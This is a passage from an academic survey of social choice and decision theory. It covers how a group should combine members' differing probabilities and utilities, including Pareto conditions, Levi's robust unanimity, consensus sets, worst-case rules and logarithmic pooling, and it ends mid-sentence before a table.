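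Dick and Jane also each expect to gain 0.01 from choosing F, and economists usually regard an exchange that benefits everyone as plainly good. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) question this in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* by comparing two exchanges that have the same mathematical form. In one, a person who values apples twice as much as bananas trades with a person who has the opposite taste. In the other, two people bet a dollar each on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. One thinks the probability is 2/3, and the other thinks it is 1/3. After the fruit trade, both people have what they like. The bettors cannot both be right about the odds, and their bet only moves money from one to the other.

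A strict subjectivist could reply that there are no correct odds, only opinions, so neither bettor is mistaken. The paper takes an intermediate view. Nobody can measure the probability that oil will cost more than $100, but people argue about such probabilities and try to change each other's minds, which would make little sense if the probabilities were purely matters of taste.

The argument from respect seems stronger, but it may support democratic sovereignty rather than the Pareto condition. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto condition from democratic sovereignty, the principle that a group's decisions are legitimate if they come from its members. Members can choose an option unanimously without all preferring it. For example, voters acting strategically may unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like less than a rival. Dick and Jane are surely entitled to choose F together, but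 it does not follow that F is better according to a belief and a set of values that belong to both of them, which is what the weak Pareto condition requires.

The case for deferring to a unanimous preference is stronger when the group has only its members' opinions to rely on. Howard Raiffa discussed a decision maker who asks a panel of experts how likely various scenarios are and how desirable their outcomes would be. The experts may all prefer one option even though their averaged probabilities and utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the decision maker should follow the averages. Metschl points out that this case differs from the duel, where society can form its own opinion about who will win. Raiffa's decision maker has no opinion apart from those of the experts, so it is harder to justify his rejecting advice on which they all agree.

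### Levi's test of borrowed beliefs

Levi replied to the theorem in *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1990). He did not object to weighted averages for agents who differ in only one respect, but for agents who differ in both, he proposed a weaker condition, which Metschl calls robust Pareto unanimity.

The group has to respect a shared preference only if every member, keeping their own utilities, would still have it under each other member's probabilities. The gentlemen's preference for the duel fails this test, because neither man would want to fight if he held the other's belief about who will win. The preference for F over G also fails, because Dick and Jane would each prefer G if they had the other's belief.

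People who disagree about probabilities can still make an agreement that passes this test. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor who cares only about his average return, puts the chance at 30% and offers to supply the $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains on average if the chance is above one in six, and Agnes gains at any chance above zero. Both would therefore still accept the deal if each held the other's belief.

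Levi's condition makes compromise possible for Dick and Jane. Pairing each of their two beliefs with each of their two utilities gives four combinations to consult, which are those of Dick, Jane, Tom and Mary in the earlier group of four. Every point in the rectangle respects all the preferences those four share, so the condition permits any P(E) from 0.1 to 0.3 with any U(r) from 0.1 to 0.4. However, Levi did not think that a group had to settle on one of these points.

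### Agreements based on shared beliefs or shared tastes

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's restricted Pareto condition applies only to acts for which every member assigns the same probability to each possible outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. In Savage's framework, where events can be divided as finely as one likes, a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probability is a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its utility is a linear combination of their utilities.

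Surprisingly, a condition about agreed chances determines how the group must treat disagreements about them. The proof starts with any event to which every member gives probability 1/2. Every member is indifferent between receiving x if the event occurs and y if it does not, and receiving y if it occurs and x if it does not. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability 1/2.

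Now take any two events, A and B. In Savage's framework there is a third event whose probability is halfway between those of A and "not B", for every member and for the group. If each member thinks A and B equally likely, each gives this third event probability 1/2. The group must do the same, so it too thinks A and B equally likely. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows the dependence is linear. Harsanyi's theorem then gives the result for utilities.

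As in Brandl's broader class of rules, the weights for beliefs need not match the weights for utilities. The theorem allows negative weights and allows one member to have all the weight, but stronger versions of the condition exclude both.

The result depends on having finely divided events. In the model with only E and "not E", Dick and Jane agree on the chances of an act's outcomes only if the act gives the same lottery in both states. The restricted condition then does not constrain the group's P(E).

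*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues 2016) uses a condition that works better in such a model. It applies to a pair of acts if all the members have the same utility for the acts' possible outcomes, up to the choice of zero and unit. This includes acts whose only possible outcomes are r* and r_*, and Dick and Jane's shared preferences between those acts restrict the group's P(E) to the range from 0.1 to 0.3. Their shared preferences between sure outcomes make the group's utility a weighted average of theirs. Together, these two restrictions leave the same rectangle as Levi's condition.

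The common-taste condition also covers members who consider a range of probabilities plausible. In the same paper's example, the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy is between 10% and 50%, while the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. To respect every agreement that holds throughout both ranges, a European policymaker could use only probabilities from 40% to 50%. The common-taste condition allows any probability from 10% to 60%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the condition would still allow any probability from 10% to 60%, but the policymaker could meet the stronger requirement only by ignoring one government.

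Similar results hold when a group only approximately respects its members' agreements about lotteries and about the likelihood of events. For a certain class of utility functions, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that such a group's utility must be approximately a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probability approximately a weighted sum of their probabilities.

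A more serious problem is that agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. In an example adapted from Mongin, one ball in ten in an urn is white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each is then asked the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew one.

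If both people answer 0.1, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. But the restricted Pareto condition requires the group to adopt the agreed probability of 0.1, as does any linear pool. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection and adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to combine their private information. The objection does not affect Dick and Jane, because they have finished talking. If the two people at the urn heard each other's answers, both would raise their probability to 1.

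### The no-betting condition

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a test that discards fewer agreements. An agreement passes if at least one probability would lead everyone affected to the same preference, given their own utilities. This probability need not be any member's own or even lie between the members' probabilities. The duel and the oil bet fail, but Agnes and Barry's agreement passes because both would want the deal if they thought the chance of success was, say, one half.

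F and G fail too. With e = 0.01, Dick's utility favours F only if P(E) is below 0.167, and Jane's favours it only if P(E) is above 0.233. For other values of e, the two limits are

0.2 − (0.015 − e) / 0.15 for Dick, and 0.2 + (0.015 − e) / 0.15 for Jane.

A single probability can satisfy both only if e is above 0.015, in which case the midpoint agent also prefers F. So the test discards exactly the versions of F and G that caused problems for a compromise.

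Even if the group had to respect only the agreements that pass the test, some of those agreements would still exclude the midpoint. Suppose A gives a 0.3 chance of r* if E occurs, while B gives a 0.2 chance of r and a 0.01 chance of r* whether or not E occurs. Both give r_* otherwise. Dick values each act at 0.03, Jane at 0.09, and the midpoint agent at 0.06. The acts to compare are now an even chance of F or A and an even chance of G or B.

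| Belief and utility | F minus G | A minus B | First option minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick's own | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Jane's own | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Jane's belief, Dick's utility | −0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Dick's belief, Jane's utility | −0.020 | −0.060 | −0.040 |
| Midpoint | −0.005 | 0 | −0.0025 |

Dick and Jane both prefer the first option. If they both held Jane's belief, they would still prefer it, because Dick would then gain more from A than he would lose from F. The agreement therefore passes the no-betting test, but the midpoint agent prefers the second option.

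With a smaller e, and with A and B exchanged where necessary, the same construction excludes every point in the rectangle except Dick's and Jane's corners. So a group with one probability and one utility has no more options under the no-betting condition than under the weak Pareto condition. Levi's condition avoids this result because it requires the preference to hold under Dick's belief as well as Jane's, and the fourth row of the table shows that the preference does not.

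Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler intend their test for judging one proposed exchange at a time, not for constructing a group's preferences. For example, a regulator could ask a pension fund and an investment bank to name a single belief under which both would gain from a trade. The regulator would need to know their attitudes to risk but not their actual beliefs.

Even for this purpose, the test's result depends on which states are listed. Suppose we add a third state that Dick and Jane both consider impossible, in which F gives r* and G gives r_*. Anyone who thought this state likely enough would prefer F, so the agreement on F now passes the test. The paper acknowledges this difficulty with the example of a state in which everyone enjoys eternal bliss. One remedy, which Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong use in a related criterion, is to consider only weighted averages of the members' probabilities.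 Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler resist this because when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and they may all be wrong. In any case, the remedy would not help with the mixtures of F and A and of G and B, because Jane's own belief supports that agreement.

### Members who share a range of probabilities

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that something like spurious unanimity can remain when everyone has the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. Two politicians are comparing the status quo, which is worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other, the values are reversed. Both politicians think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. They judge one policy to be at least as good as another only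 if it does at least as well at every probability in that range.

If the probability is 0.8, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to the first politician. If it is 0.2, the reform is worth 10 to the second. So neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Kurata and Nakamura consider a principle that would then require the group to withhold that judgement too. But a group that averages the two utilities values the reform at −20 in both states, so it ranks the status quo higher. The politicians agree only because the reform is better for each of them in a different part of their common range of probabilities.

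Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when the members' tastes are diverse, this principle allows the group's utility to give weight to several members only if they all have the same single probability. If they share a range of probabilities instead, one member's tastes must determine the group's. The ordinary Pareto condition, by contrast, allows everyone to have weight as long as their ranges overlap.

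It is less clear that a group should respect this kind of agreement. Neither politician prefers the reform, and overriding two people who decline to rank a pair of policies seems less objectionable than overriding two people who want the same thing. Still, the example shows that people with the same beliefs can agree for incompatible reasons.

The principle gives better results if it applies only where the members have common tastes. The group's set of probabilities must then contain some weighted average of the members' probabilities, whichever one is picked from each member's range. For example, suppose one member's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the other's is 0.2 to 0.3. The group cannot use 0.8 alone, because the picks could be 0.6 and 0.3, and 0.8 does not lie between them. It could use 0.5 alone, which lies between every possible pair of picks. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with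 reservation of judgment under risk*, study the same principle for lotteries with known chances and obtain workable rules without this restriction.

### Where belief ends and value begins

All the weakened conditions assume that we can separate what people believe from what they value. Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, argues that this separation depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. For example, the directors of a company may first treat owning a factory in Europe as a single outcome, then divide it into owning the factory when the euro rises and owning it when the euro does not. Their disagreement about the factory's value may then turn out to be partly a disagreement about whether the euro will rise.

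This kind of redescription can reverse a group's choice between F and G. Suppose r is a ticket that yields r* if some other event D occurs and r_* if it does not. Dick gives D a probability of 0.1 and Jane gives it 0.4, so r has a utility of 0.1 for Dick and 0.4 for Jane. Both consider D independent of E. Under this description, they have the same utilities for the final outcomes, r* and r_*, and differ only in their beliefs about D and E.

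On this description, the preference for F over G is no longer spurious. Dick would still prefer F by 0.01 if he adopted all of Jane's beliefs, and Jane would still prefer it if she adopted all of his. Levi's condition, the common-taste condition and the no-betting condition now all require the group to choose F. A group at the midpoint, which chose G when r was simply a prize, must change its choice even though neither Dick nor Jane has changed their mind about anything.

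Hild proves that this problem is general. Under certain assumptions, such as Pareto optimality, a group that uses Levi's method will keep reversing its choice indefinitely as the description becomes more detailed. To avoid such reversals, the group has to rely only on the members' actual expected utilities, and that brings back the original impossibility.

Mongin reports a similar criticism of a school of economists, including Hammond, who apply the Pareto condition to outcomes but not to uncertain prospects. An outcome in a model usually has further uncertain consequences, so it is itself a kind of prospect. This school also leaves open what the group should believe.

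One could reply that the right description is detailed enough that people's remaining differences are purely matters of taste. Such a description is easy to find for the duel, because both men want to live and who would win is a question of fact. It is much harder to find for a factory or a bridge, because its value to people depends on what they expect it to lead to. Levi later wrote that his disagreement with Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish was ultimately about how far beliefs and value judgements can be separated.

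## Groups that leave some options unranked

Dick prefers a 0.2 chance of r* to the bet on E, and Jane prefers the bet. A group with one probability and one utility must prefer one of these options or be indifferent between them, because the ordering axiom requires completeness. If the group may leave some pairs unranked, it can respect every shared preference without adopting all of either member's preferences.

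Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them. If a group is indifferent between the bet on E and a 0.2 chance of r*, it must prefer a 0.21 chance of r* to the bet. But Dick and Jane also disagree about whether the 0.21 chance is better than the bet, so the group can leave those two options unranked too.

### Levi's admissible options

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, starts from the idea that two people who are sure of incompatible things can begin a joint inquiry by treating both as open possibilities. He wants Dick and Jane to do something similar with their probabilities for E, and concludes that the group should treat both probabilities as permissible to use. The group cannot instead be unsure which probability is right, because if it thought 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely to be right, it would in effect have a probability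 of 0.2 and would no longer be suspending judgement. Levi takes this argument from Savage.

On his theory, the permissible probabilities form a convex set, so any weighted average of two permissible probabilities is also permissible. The same holds for utilities, and the group may pair any permissible probability with any permissible utility. For Dick and Jane, this gives the whole rectangle. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility for at least one permissible pair. The group must choose an admissible option, but expected utility does not determine which one.

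This rule permits Dick and Jane to choose G, although both prefer F. With e = 0.01, the midpoint agent values G at 0.081 and F at 0.076. One such pair is enough to make G admissible. F is also admissible because it is best for both Dick and Jane.

Levi's main argument for convexity uses two allies who must agree on a war policy. George wants to stay the course, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. They have the same values and differ only in their probabilities. Suppose each gives his favourite policy an expected utility of 1 and the other's favourite 0. If both value the phased withdrawal at 0.9, it seems an obvious choice. But if George's and Tony's own probabilities are the only permissible ones, the phased withdrawal is inadmissible, because neither man ranks it first. If averages of their probabilities are also permissible, it becomes admissible, because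 under an equal average it is worth 0.9 and the other two policies are worth 0.5 each. If both men value it at only 0.4, no average makes it best, and Levi thinks the group should rule it out.

Convexity is a problem because averaging can destroy a judgement that everyone shares. *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups* (Seidenfeld, 2012) describes two experts who both think that a patient's allergy has nothing to do with the weather in China. One gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and a certain kind of weather 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. The equal average of their beliefs gives the allergy a probability of 0.5, but this rises to 0.56 if that weather occurs. A group that wants to keep the experts' shared view that the two are unrelated cannot treat this average as permissible.

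### Consensus sets

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane start from the preferences that all members of a group share. The group's consensus set contains every probability-utility pair that agrees with all of these preferences, and the group prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every pair in the set. By the 1989 theorem, the consensus set for Dick and Jane contains only their own two pairs. The group therefore prefers F to G, as both of them do, and leaves unranked any two acts they disagree about.

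A set of two separate points is neither convex nor connected. Adding members changes its shape.

| Group | Consensus set |
|---|---|
| Dick and Jane | Their two corners of the rectangle |
| Dick, Jane and Tom | The two edges that meet at Tom's corner |
| Dick, Jane and Ruth | Dick's point and a separate curve from Jane to Ruth |
| Dick, Jane, Tom and Mary | The whole rectangle |

The curve for Ruth's group comes from the weighted-sum theorem. Apart from the members' own pairs, it contains the pairs that some set of weights can reproduce exactly. For example, weights of 1/3 for Dick, 1/4 for Jane and 5/12 for Ruth reproduce P(E) = 0.4 with U(r) = 0.2. No such curve leads to Dick's point, so a compromise in this group cannot be arbitrarily close to Dick's opinions without being identical to them.

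Levi assigns Dick and Jane the same rectangle as the consensus set for the group of four, because even for the pair he includes Tom's and Mary's combinations of belief and value.

### The representation theorem of 1995

A consensus set describes the preferences of a group whose members are known. Such a set might also describe any incomplete preferences, whoever holds them. *Decisions Without Ordering* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) examines beliefs and values separately. If the utilities are given, incomplete preferences over gambles lead to a set of probabilities, and a preferred gamble has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. If the probabilities are given, the preferences lead to a set of lexicographic utilities. These use a second scale to break ties in the first, as in the rule that copied Dick but let Jane decide whenever he was indifferent.

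Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) proved a theorem for the case where neither probabilities nor utilities are given. They replace the ordering axiom with the requirement that strict preference be transitive and that no two acts each be preferred to the other. They keep independence and use a form of the Archimedean axiom that suits incomplete preferences. Preferences that satisfy these conditions can be represented by a set of expected utilities, and one act is preferred to another when it has the higher value under all of them. With two further axioms about state-independence, the set consists of probability and utility pairs. The proof extends the incomplete preferences one comparison at a time until they are complete. It can't rely on separating convex sets with a plane, as the proof of the weighted-sum theorem did, because the representing set may be disconnected.

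So a group that gives up completeness can keep most of the structure of Bayesian decision theory by using a set of pairs instead of a single pair. The theorem also applies to one person who can't decide between several opinions. Her preferences have the same form as those of a group whose members each hold one opinion.

The utilities in the theorem are only "almost" state-independent, partly because of the strong Pareto condition. No state-independent pair satisfies this condition for Dick and Jane, but a weighted sum that gives Jane a weight of 0.01 does. In that sum, the value of r is 0.109 if E occurs and 0.102 if it does not, and making Jane's weight smaller can bring the two values arbitrarily close.

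### Reasons first or preferences first

Levi accepts the 1989 theorem and agrees that the averages of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities cannot all be permissible. He also agrees with Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish that a group should choose only options that are best for some permissible pair. They disagree about which pairs are permissible.

In Levi's account, a group first works out which beliefs and which values its members can treat as open, then evaluates acts. He argues that the permissible beliefs should depend only on the evidence. Suppose Dick and Jane both have U(r) = 0.1 and differ only about the probability of E. Their consensus set then includes every P(E) from 0.1 to 0.3. If Jane's utility for r rises to 0.11, the set shrinks to two points, where P(E) is 0.1 and 0.3. It is odd that 0.2 should stop being permissible when nobody has learned anything about E.

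Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish derive beliefs and values from preferences. On their approach, 0.2 is lost because no utility for r can accompany it without contradicting a preference that Dick and Jane share. The loss need not mean that 0.2 has become a worse estimate of how likely E is. This seems a good answer if the consensus set only summarizes what the two will agree to do. It is less satisfactory if the group also has to state an opinion about E, for example by publishing a forecast, because readers would not expect the forecast to depend on how much Jane likes r.

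Levi's approach permits a choice that both members reject, which is acceptable only if their agreement on F is spurious. It also depends on how the group describes outcomes, since G stops being admissible once the group describes r as a ticket on event D. The philosopher Stephen Leeds raised a general objection of this kind in 1990, and Levi replied in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (1999). The consensus rule doesn't depend on how outcomes are described because it uses only Dick's and Jane's expected utilities.

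Both sides can claim to ask less of the group. Levi says that convexity keeps the group open-minded, because the group then rules out fewer probabilities and utilities. But ruling out fewer also leaves the group with fewer preferences, and it lacks the preference for F, though its members have no doubt about that preference.

### Choosing when the group has no preference

Dick and Jane disagree about how to rank the bet on E against any lottery with a chance of r* between 0.1 and 0.3. If they have to choose between the bet and such a lottery, they need a second-stage rule, which applies only where the group's preferences don't settle the choice.

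If such a rule settled every unranked pair and the resulting ranking satisfied all four axioms, the group would be a Bayesian agent that respected every shared preference. By the 1989 theorem, its preferences would then have to match Dick's or Jane's. Any other such rule that settles every pair must violate at least one axiom.

Using the midpoint agent to settle disagreements, for example, breaks transitivity. Let L be a lottery with a 0.0785 chance of r*.

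| Agent | F | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.0485 | 0.0385 | 0.0785 |
| Jane | 0.1275 | 0.1175 | 0.0785 |
| Midpoint | 0.0760 | 0.0810 | 0.0785 |

Dick prefers L to both F and G, and Jane prefers both F and G to L, so the midpoint agent decides those two comparisons. It puts G above L and L above F. But the group must put F above G, because Dick and Jane both prefer F to G. The group's preferences are therefore cyclic, which exposes it to a money pump.

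A weighted sum of expected utilities avoids the circle and breaks only state-independence, but Dick and Jane would have to agree on the weights.

A more cautious rule compares worst cases. For each option, the group finds the lowest expected utility that any permissible pair gives it, then chooses the option with the highest minimum. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, study this as a complete decision rule called Γ-maximin. Levi's theory allows it as a second stage, after the group has removed the inadmissible options.

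Combined with Levi's rectangle, the rule can require a choice that both members oppose. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the group gets r* if E does not occur and r_* if it does. On tails, it gets whichever of F and G it chose before the toss. The lowest value over the rectangle is always at a corner.

| Belief and utility | F on tails | G on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Dick's own | 0.474 | 0.469 |
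| Jane's own | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| Dick's belief, Jane's utility | 0.486 | 0.496 |
| Jane's belief, Dick's utility | 0.378 | 0.388 |

Dick and Jane both prefer F on tails. But F and G are both admissible, and the worst case is 0.378 with F and 0.388 with G, so the rule selects G. These figures combine Jane's belief with Dick's utility, a combination neither of them holds. Levi's first stage only permits G, which neither member's expected utility supports, but the second stage requires it.

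If the group uses the consensus set of Dick and Jane to choose between two options, it can't choose the one they both like less, because the option they both prefer also has the higher minimum expected utility. But comparing options by their minimum expected utility still violates independence, as Seidenfeld points out, and this can leave the group worse off whatever happens.

Suppose that the coin again gives the group r* on heads if E does not occur. On tails, the group now chooses between the bet on E and a lottery with a 0.15 chance of r*. If it could commit itself to the bet, it would have a 0.5 chance of r* whether or not E occurred. After tails, however, the bet's worst case is Dick's value of 0.1, so the group takes the lottery. With the lottery on tails, the arrangement is worth 0.525 to Dick and 0.425 to Jane. A group that foresees this will exchange the arrangement for a 0.45 chance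 of r*, which is better than the worst case of 0.425. It therefore ends up with a 0.45 chance, although the plan of taking the bet on tails was open to it and would have given 0.5.

Kadane and colleagues regard independence as necessary to prevent a form of Dutch book (a series of choices that together guarantee a loss) in problems with several steps. This is a reason to give up completeness and keep independence, but a second-stage rule that compares worst cases brings the same danger back. Such a rule seems to express caution rather than a preference, so it need not satisfy an axiom about preferences, but a group that follows it still loses a 0.05 chance of r*.

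Comparing worst cases also treats Dick's and Jane's utility numbers as comparable. On their present scales, r for certain has a worst case of 0.1 and a 0.2 chance of r* has a worst case of 0.2, so the group takes the lottery. If Dick's scale ran from 0 to 10, r would be worth 1 to him and 0.4 to Jane, and the lottery 2 to him and 0.2 to her. The group would then take r, although nobody's preferences had changed.

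A group that faces similar decisions repeatedly can use its disagreements to learn. Seidenfeld describes a clinical trial, the subject of a 1996 book edited by Kadane, that compared two drugs for controlling blood pressure during open-heart surgery. Five experts agreed on the goal of keeping blood pressure close to a target, but had different opinions about which drug would achieve it for each of 16 types of patient. The researchers updated all five opinions as results came in. If every expert expected the same drug to do better for the next patient, that patient received it. When the experts disagreed, the researchers chose the drug that would make the outcome most informative, for example by balancing the numbers on each drug. Each patient therefore received a drug that at least one expert thought best. Dick and Jane can't learn this way if they have only one act to choose.

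### What the group gives up

A group with incomplete preferences can make a series of permitted choices that leaves it with something every member considers worse than what it started with. Suppose Dick and Jane start with a 0.25 chance of r*. They may exchange it for the bet on E, because they disagree about which is better. They may then exchange the bet for a 0.15 chance of r*, because they disagree about that pair too. Yet both prefer the 0.25 chance to the 0.15 chance.

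The usual remedy is for the group to refuse any option it ranks below one it has already given up. Dick and Jane may then exchange the 0.25 chance for the bet, but must refuse to exchange the bet for the 0.15 chance. This makes their choices depend on their history, since a group with the same opinions could accept the 0.15 chance if it had started with the bet. That drawback seems tolerable, because the group's preferences required neither exchange and it is reasonable to remember what one has traded away.

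The group's opinions also become harder to infer from its choices. When a Bayesian agent chooses the bet on E over a 0.2 chance of r*, an observer can conclude that the agent's P(E) is at least 0.2. When Dick and Jane choose the bet together, the observer learns only that at least one of them doesn't prefer the 0.2 chance of r*. To find out more, the observer has to ask which choices the group would have considered permissible.

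The most practical drawback is that the group may have very few preferences. In a large group with varied opinions, almost every decision may depend on the second-stage rule. The theorem of Danan and colleagues allows a group to reduce this problem by adopting an overlap between its members' ranges of probabilities, but Dick and Jane have no overlap because each has a single, different probability.

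## Choosing among three or more options and learning from new evidence

If Dick and Jane share a utility function and differ only in their beliefs, a group that averages their probabilities keeps every preference they share. But each shared preference is between only two acts at one time, so the group can still have problems when it chooses among three or more options or learns something new.

### A treatment that neither doctor would choose

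Seidenfeld's example of the allergy and the weather in China also shows a problem that can arise with three options. Suppose the two experts are doctors named Ames and Bell. Ames gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and the weather 0.2, while Bell gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both doctors consider the allergy and the weather independent, and both assign a utility of 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't.

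Suppose treatment T1 works only if the patient does not have the allergy, and T2 works only if he does. Under a third option, T3, the patient gets T2 if the weather occurs and T1 if it does not. Getting the weather report reduces T3's value by 0.01. For Ames, T3 is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.55. For Bell, it is worth 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.01, which is also 0.55.

| Opinion | T1 | T2 | T3 |
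|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Bell | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Ames would choose T1 and Bell would choose T2, but a group that averages their probabilities with equal weights would choose T3. The group would also choose T3 with any other weight for Bell between 1/4 and 3/4.

This violates neither Pareto condition, because the doctors disagree about every pair of treatments. Ames prefers T1 to T3 and T3 to T2, and Bell has the opposite preferences. But both doctors prefer T3 to tossing a fair coin between T1 and T2, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the weak Pareto condition requires the group to prefer T3 to the coin toss. A Bayesian group values the coin toss at the average of T1 and T2, so it must also rank T3 above at least one of them.

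To exclude T3, the group would need a rule about choices from a whole list, such as choosing only what at least one member would choose from that list, because no condition on pairs can exclude it. Like George and Tony's phased withdrawal, T3 is admissible if the group permits every average of its members' probabilities, but not if it permits only the members' own probabilities. The group's preferences between pairs are the same in both cases, because an act that both doctors prefer is also better under every average.

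T3 makes sense as a bargain because each doctor expects the weather to select their own favourite treatment with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the coin. If we rescale each doctor's values so that the worst treatment is 0 and the best is 1, T3 is worth 0.75 to both. The treatments then match the three acts in Brandl's example against Arrow's independence condition. In that example, the group can reasonably rank first an act that is nobody's favourite.

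T3 is much harder to defend as a joint medical opinion. The group prefers it because averaging the doctors' probabilities links the allergy to the weather, although neither doctor thinks the two are connected. If the patient had asked for the doctors' consensus, he could fairly object to paying for a weather report.

### Averaging before or after learning

Now suppose the doctors learn that the weather has occurred. Ames still gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and Bell still gives it 0.6, since both consider the weather irrelevant to it. If they average their probabilities after hearing the report, they get 0.5, but if they average first and then update the average by Bayes' rule, they get 0.56.

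Updating the average changes the doctors' weights. Bell gave the weather a probability of 0.8 and Ames gave it 0.2, so after the report Bell has four times Ames's weight. The average becomes 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. In general, each member's weight is multiplied by the probability that member gave to what happened. This reweighting is reasonable if the doctors were predicting the patient's blood test, but a good weather forecast is no reason to trust Bell more about allergies.

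A group that averages afresh after each piece of news can lose money whatever happens. Suppose Ames and Bell bet together, valuing money in proportion to its amount, and make these trades:

- they pay $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if the patient has the allergy, with a full refund if the weather does not occur;
- they pay $1.90 for a ticket that pays $4 if the weather occurs;
- if the weather occurs, they sell the allergy ticket for $51.

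Each trade looks favourable when they make it. At the start, their average values the allergy ticket at $56 if the weather occurs and the other ticket at $2. After the report, their new average values the allergy ticket at only $50. But they end up $1.90 poorer whether or not the weather occurs. If it does, they lose $4 on the allergy ticket and gain $2.10 on the other, and if it does not, they lose $1.90 on the other ticket.

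The doctors could avoid this by averaging only once and then updating the result by Bayes' rule as the group's own opinion. After the report, the group would keep its 0.56. This is still a weighted average of 0.4 and 0.6, so the group would respect every preference the doctors currently share. However, the group's opinion would depend on when the doctors averaged, and Bell would keep the extra weight earned by forecasting the weather.

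### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the group learns before or after pooling. For two members, it sets

P(s) = C × P₁(s)^(1 − w) × P₂(s)^w

for every state s, where w is the second member's weight and C is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose both members learn that some event B has occurred. Each then gives zero to the states outside B and divides the probability of every state inside B by their old probability for B. If they pool these new probabilities, every state inside B has its old product divided by

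P₁(B)^(1 − w) × P₂(B)^w.

This number is the same for every state, so it cancels when the group rescales. The result is the old pool restricted to B and rescaled, which is also what Bayes' rule gives if the group pools first.

The argument also works for evidence that rules out no state, such as a radio forecast of rain. Each member multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of hearing that forecast in that state. If the members agree about these chances, the pool contains that chance as a factor exactly once, because the weights add up to one.

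The logarithmic pool also preserves the doctors' shared view that the allergy and the weather are independent, so learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. With equal weights, it gives each a probability of 0.5. T3 is then worth 0.49, so the group ranks it below T1 and T2. But that value also puts T3 below the coin toss, which is worth 0.5, and this violates the weak Pareto condition because both doctors prefer T3 to the coin toss.

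With three or more states, the pool can also change a probability that everyone agrees on, as it did for Dick and Jane. If Ames gives three states the probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and Bell gives them (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the pool gives the first state about 0.32. Disagreement lowers the geometric mean, so rescaling moves probability towards states that the members agree on. If we merge the last two states, both doctors give the probabilities (0.3, 0.7), and the pool does not change them. The group's opinion about the first state therefore depends on how finely we divide the others.

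Linear pooling avoids this problem as long as redescribing the states doesn't change the members' own probabilities. Dietrich (2021) argues in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that it often does, because dividing a state can draw people's attention to possibilities they had overlooked, and they may then reasonably revise their opinions about other states too. This is a fair point about practice, but it doesn't apply to the example above, where neither doctor revises anything.

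### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asks which groups can both maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. He considers rules that turn the members' preferences into group preferences, for every combination of beliefs in which the members all consider at least one state possible. The members' utilities may differ, but they stay fixed. He requires that:

- when everyone learns the same event, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that event;
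- when all the members have the same probabilities, the group is indifferent between two acts if every member is;
- small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

If there are at least three states, a rule meets these requirements exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probability is a logarithmic pool of the members' probabilities. The belief weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The utility weights are separate and can be negative unless the Pareto requirement is strengthened.

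The part about beliefs has an intuitive proof. Learning that either s or t is true doesn't change anyone's odds between s and t, so the group's odds between them can depend only on the members' odds between them. If there is a third state u, the odds of s against u equal the odds of s against t multiplied by the odds of t against u, for each member and for the group. The function that turns members' odds into group odds must therefore turn products into products. The only continuous functions that do this raise each member's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results, which gives the logarithmic pool. With only two states there is no u, and learning an event either changes nothing or reveals the true state, so linear pooling also meets the requirements.

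Dietrich illustrates the theorem with a variant of the duel. The second gentleman may have a better weapon, and he no longer minds dying. Both men want to fight, both before and after they learn that the second gentleman has no better weapon. With equal weights, and with calling off the duel worth 0, the group values the duel as follows:

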